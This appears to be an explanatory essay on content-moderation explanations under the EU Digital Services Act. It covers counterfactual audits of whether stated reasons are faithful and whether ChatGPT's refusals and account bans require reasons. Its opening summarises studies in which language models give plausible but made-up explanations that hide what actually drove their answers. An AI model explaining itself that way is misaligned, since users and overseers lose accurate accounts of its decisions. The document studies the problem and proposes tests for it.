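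Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers "yes" to both and argues plausibly each time must be making up at least one argument to fit its answer. The share of pairs showing this pattern ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

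Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the test that planted an influence the model might leave out of its explanation, and almost perfectly on the test that only checked for contradictions. Because the tests measure different things, a platform that advertised its explanations as "99.9% faithful" would have to say which test it had used.

These models are all well behind the newest ones, and none of the questions were about moderation. A platform would have to test its own system on its own kind of decisions before relying on what the system writes about itself.

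### The counterfactual test

One way to do this is to change the feature that an explanation cites and see whether the decision changes.

1. Draw a random sample of removals that one version of the software made, and note which part of the post each explanation blames.
2. Edit each post to take out that part and change as little else as possible. In Ana's post, "thrown in the river" could become "voted out".
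3. Run the same version of the software on the edited posts and count how many it now leaves up.
4. Go back to the original posts, edit a phrase that the explanation did not mention, and count again. This gives the rate at which decisions change because of any small edit, or by chance.

Suppose that the sample contains 400 posts. The software leaves up 240 of them after the edit to the cited phrase and 20 after the control edit:

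240/400 − 20/400 = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

The cited phrases mattered, because changing them reversed decisions 55 percentage points more often than changing something else. With 400 posts, the 60% figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The test would also expose the false explanation in Ana's case, since the software would remove her post even without the river.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version in *Walk the Talk?* They had a language model edit individual details in questions, measured how much each detail affected the answers, and compared that effect with how often the explanations mentioned the detail. In questions designed to reveal social bias, they found cases where a person's social group influenced the answer but the explanation cited other details.

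A true explanation can fail the test. If a post contains two threats and the explanation cites one, deleting that one doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough to take the post down. Some of the 160 posts that stayed down in the example may be like this. A tester can check by deleting both threats, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the post.

An explanation can also leave out something important and still pass a test that checks whether removing the cited content changes the decision. For example, software might remove posts containing an insult only when the rest of the post is in a minority dialect. Each explanation cites the insult, and deleting the insult saves the post every time, so the explanations score 100%. To find the bias, the tester has to keep the insult and change the dialect, which requires already suspecting that dialect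 matters.

Some features of a post are hard to edit in isolation. Removing the sarcasm from a sentence changes other things about it, and an awkward edit may itself change the outcome. Other causes, such as the user's earlier violations or the number of reports, aren't in the post, so the tester has to change the account data too.

Even a perfect result would show only that the explanation names a cause of the decision. If the software mistakes a harmless idiom for a threat and cites the idiom, its explanation is faithful even though the decision is wrong.

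The platform would also have to keep old versions of its software, with their instructions and settings, or nobody could rerun last month's decisions. Outsiders can't run the test on the public database, so auditors, regulators or vetted researchers would have to run it.

### Where people already use language models

Language models already help decide what breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists "reasoning models" among the company's detection tools, alongside older methods such as blocklists and file matching. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described software built on its own AI models that checks shared ChatGPT conversations and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users create). The software can automatically remove a GPT from OpenAI's public store.

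Researchers have used language models to link TikTok's vague statements to its rules. The statements in the database are repetitive, which suggests that few large platforms use language models to write them yet.

Models could also help at the start of the process, when a user reports illegal content. Under Article 16, the report should explain why the content is illegal, which is difficult for someone without legal training. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI assistance with 450 people in Germany. Each participant saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law applied and explain the choice.

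A third of the participants had no AI assistance. Another third saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both assisted groups, the AI's advice was right for one illegal post and, by design, wrong for the other.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
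| Correct provision when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 3.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance when the advice was right, but it is far too large for that when the advice was wrong. A single confident reason misled many people, especially when the suggested provision was close to the correct one. Participants chose better provisions, but neither kind of assistance improved the explanations they wrote themselves.

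The arguments might work less well in a real product. Sekwenz and colleagues often gave the less relevant provisions minimal or placeholder arguments, but a real assistant might produce plausible arguments for all of them.

The participants were reporting posts, not reading statements of reasons, but a user who receives one fluent reason for a removal, or a moderator who reviews the appeal, is in a similar position to the participants who saw a single suggestion. A platform could test whether users and moderators catch more mistakes when the statement also gives the best argument for leaving the post up.

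### Two views of what reasons are for

Whether an unfaithful explanation is a failure depends on what one thinks reasons are for. On the justification view, reasons must show that a decision is acceptable under the rules but need not describe how the decision-maker reached it. On the causal view, they must name what produced the decision. Brandes finds the same distinction in law, where the scholar Cobbe separates how a public body made a decision from why, and in computer science, where Henin and Le Métayer argue that explanations and justifications differ in kind.

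The justification view has much in its favour. Human officials can't fully report why they decided as they did either, and someone affected by a decision mainly needs grounds they can dispute. Ana can reply that the river was a joke, but a classifier score of 0.93 gives her nothing to dispute. If a post threatens someone, the platform should remove it, whatever caused the software to flag it.

However, the administrative law this view draws on doesn't accept a justification just because it sounds good. Brandes explains that US courts let an agency elaborate later on the grounds it gave at the time, but not add new ones. The EU's Court of Justice requires a statement of reasons to disclose clearly the reasoning the institution followed, and treats an inadequate statement as a defect even if the decision itself was lawful. A general rule in Australia requires written reasons to set out the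 findings on the important facts and refer to the evidence for them.

A platform that adopted the justification view properly would therefore have to commit to its grounds when it made the decision, and reverse the decision if those grounds failed. Once a reviewer agreed that Ana was joking, the platform would have to restore the post. It could not defend the old decision by citing the scam list, though it could make a new decision on that ground, with a new statement and a new right to appeal. Platforms would be more careful about generating explanations if they were bound by them.

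The best argument for the causal view is that a justification can be correct in every case and still hide discrimination. Suppose software removes 90% of insults in a minority dialect but only 30% of the same insults in the standard language. Every removed post contained an insult, so every statement correctly cites the rule against insults. The unfairness is in the insults the software left up, and platforms don't file statements about those. US credit law follows the causal view for a similar reason.

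On this view, a statement would have to identify what triggered the decision (a report, a list or a classifier), which part of the post it responded to, whether a person reviewed it, and which version of the software was running. The platform should take these details from its log, not from a model that writes an explanation afterwards. Some of these details would help spammers, and others would mean nothing to most users. If a large language model made the decision, the platform may not know the cause.

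Article 17 of the DSA has elements of both views. The explanation of why the content breaks a rule is a justification. But Husovec lists "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" among the things every statement must contain, which concerns what happened. In a complaint about YouTube, GFF likewise argues that platforms must give enough detail about the facts behind the decision. The sentence about the river might pass as a justification, but it would misstate what the platform relied on.

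Platforms could meet both demands by having software fill in the trigger from the log, in standard wording if necessary, and then having a language model explain how the rule applies to the post, using only that trigger. Ana would learn that the link was the problem and why the platform bans such links. Finding hidden causes, such as the dialect, would still require an audit.

### Whether ChatGPT owes its users reasons

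These questions also matter for AI assistants because the assistants refuse requests and their providers close accounts and block search results. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

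Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold for designation. They note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and that the status of the chat function is still open. The extra duties that come with designation apply from January 2027.

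They do not include a duty to explain individual decisions. Article 17 applies to hosting services of any size and Article 24(5) to online platforms, and a search engine is not automatically a hosting service or an online platform. According to Recital 41, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a company whose services fall into several categories must meet the duties of each. Whether these articles apply therefore depends on what OpenAI restricted. No court seems to have ruled on any of these cases, so the table gives the most likely reading.

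| OpenAI's action | Reasons for the person affected (Article 17) | Public filing (Article 24(5)) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a GPT from its public store | Yes | Probably |
| Removes a post from its public developer forum | Yes | Probably |
| Disables a user's link to a shared conversation | Probably | Probably not |
| Closes an account because of the user's prompts | Probably | Unclear |
| Leaves a website out of search answers | Only if links count as hosted content | No |
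| ChatGPT refuses a request | Probably not | Probably not |

Public GPTs are the part of ChatGPT that most easily counts as an online platform under the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that OpenAI acts as a platform because it stores these GPTs at their creators' request and makes them available to any registered user. OpenAI could reply that the GPT store is a minor, ancillary feature of ChatGPT, and that the DSA exempts such features from the platform duties. OpenAI also stores shared conversations, but it arguably doesn't distribute them to the public, because people need the link to find them.

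**Refusals.** Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers are not hosted content, because the model, rather than the user, produces them. The duty in Article 17 concerns information that a user provided. If ChatGPT declines to write a phishing email, the user's prompt is still in the conversation, so OpenAI has not restricted anything the user supplied.

A user could argue instead that the refusal suspends the service "in part", which Article 17 does cover. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives this argument a little support, since it explains that the company counted warnings to users as suspensions of the service. But the user can ask something else immediately after a refusal, so "suspension" seems the wrong word. It would fit a week-long block on generating images much better. Article 86 of the AI Act is unlikely to entitle the user to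 an explanation, since ordinary chatbot conversations aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

For account bans, the main question is whether OpenAI hosts its users' prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse think it does, because users expect to return to old conversations and the service needs the earlier messages to continue them. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) is more doubtful, on the grounds that a company whose software creates content may not be an intermediary at all. The hosting view seems stronger for bans, because someone who loses an account also loses the conversations and files stored in it, much like a customer whose cloud storage provider closes their account.

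OpenAI's policy is weaker than Article 17 would require. It says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, although the policy applies worldwide and OpenAI might do more in the EU. The cover letter for 2025 mentions the right to complain under Article 20, which applies only to online platforms, so OpenAI apparently accepts that some of its services are platforms.

In its 2024 report, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can lead to a ban, while people typically review the individual violations. A faithful statement of reasons for such a ban would have to list the earlier violations, because the last prompt alone might not have been enough for a ban.

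OpenAI blocks some search results and may leave out sites that contain, for example, exposed personal data. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function is a hosting service because it stores information from users, and Lorente and Gardhouse make a similar argument about search engines in general. That classification would not help a newspaper missing from ChatGPT's answers, because the stored information is the searcher's query and the restriction affects the newspaper's page. According to Husovec, search engines would owe reasons to delisted websites if the search engines counted as hosting services with respect to their links.

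Even then, not every omission would need an explanation. Husovec suggests that a platform owes individual reasons when it targets specific items, for example with a blacklist, but only a general disclosure when it changes how it ranks a whole type of content. By that standard, OpenAI would have to explain why it blocked a particular page but not why the model used another source, and the newspaper would have trouble telling which had happened.

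Outsiders can study a chatbot's refusals more easily than a social network's removals, even without a statement of reasons. Anyone can run a counterfactual test without OpenAI's help by sending ChatGPT two versions of a request that differ in one detail and counting the refusals. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to audit how chatbots moderate election-related content across languages and interfaces.

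Such a test can show that a request fails in one language and succeeds in another, but not why. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* lists several points at which a company can moderate an AI search tool, including training, the standing instructions it gives the model, the selection of sources, and filters on questions and answers. Researchers would need internal data to find out which of these caused a refusal. The designation may help them get it. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to give vetted researchers access to OpenAI's data, and they also see a case for including the chat function in the company's risk assessments.
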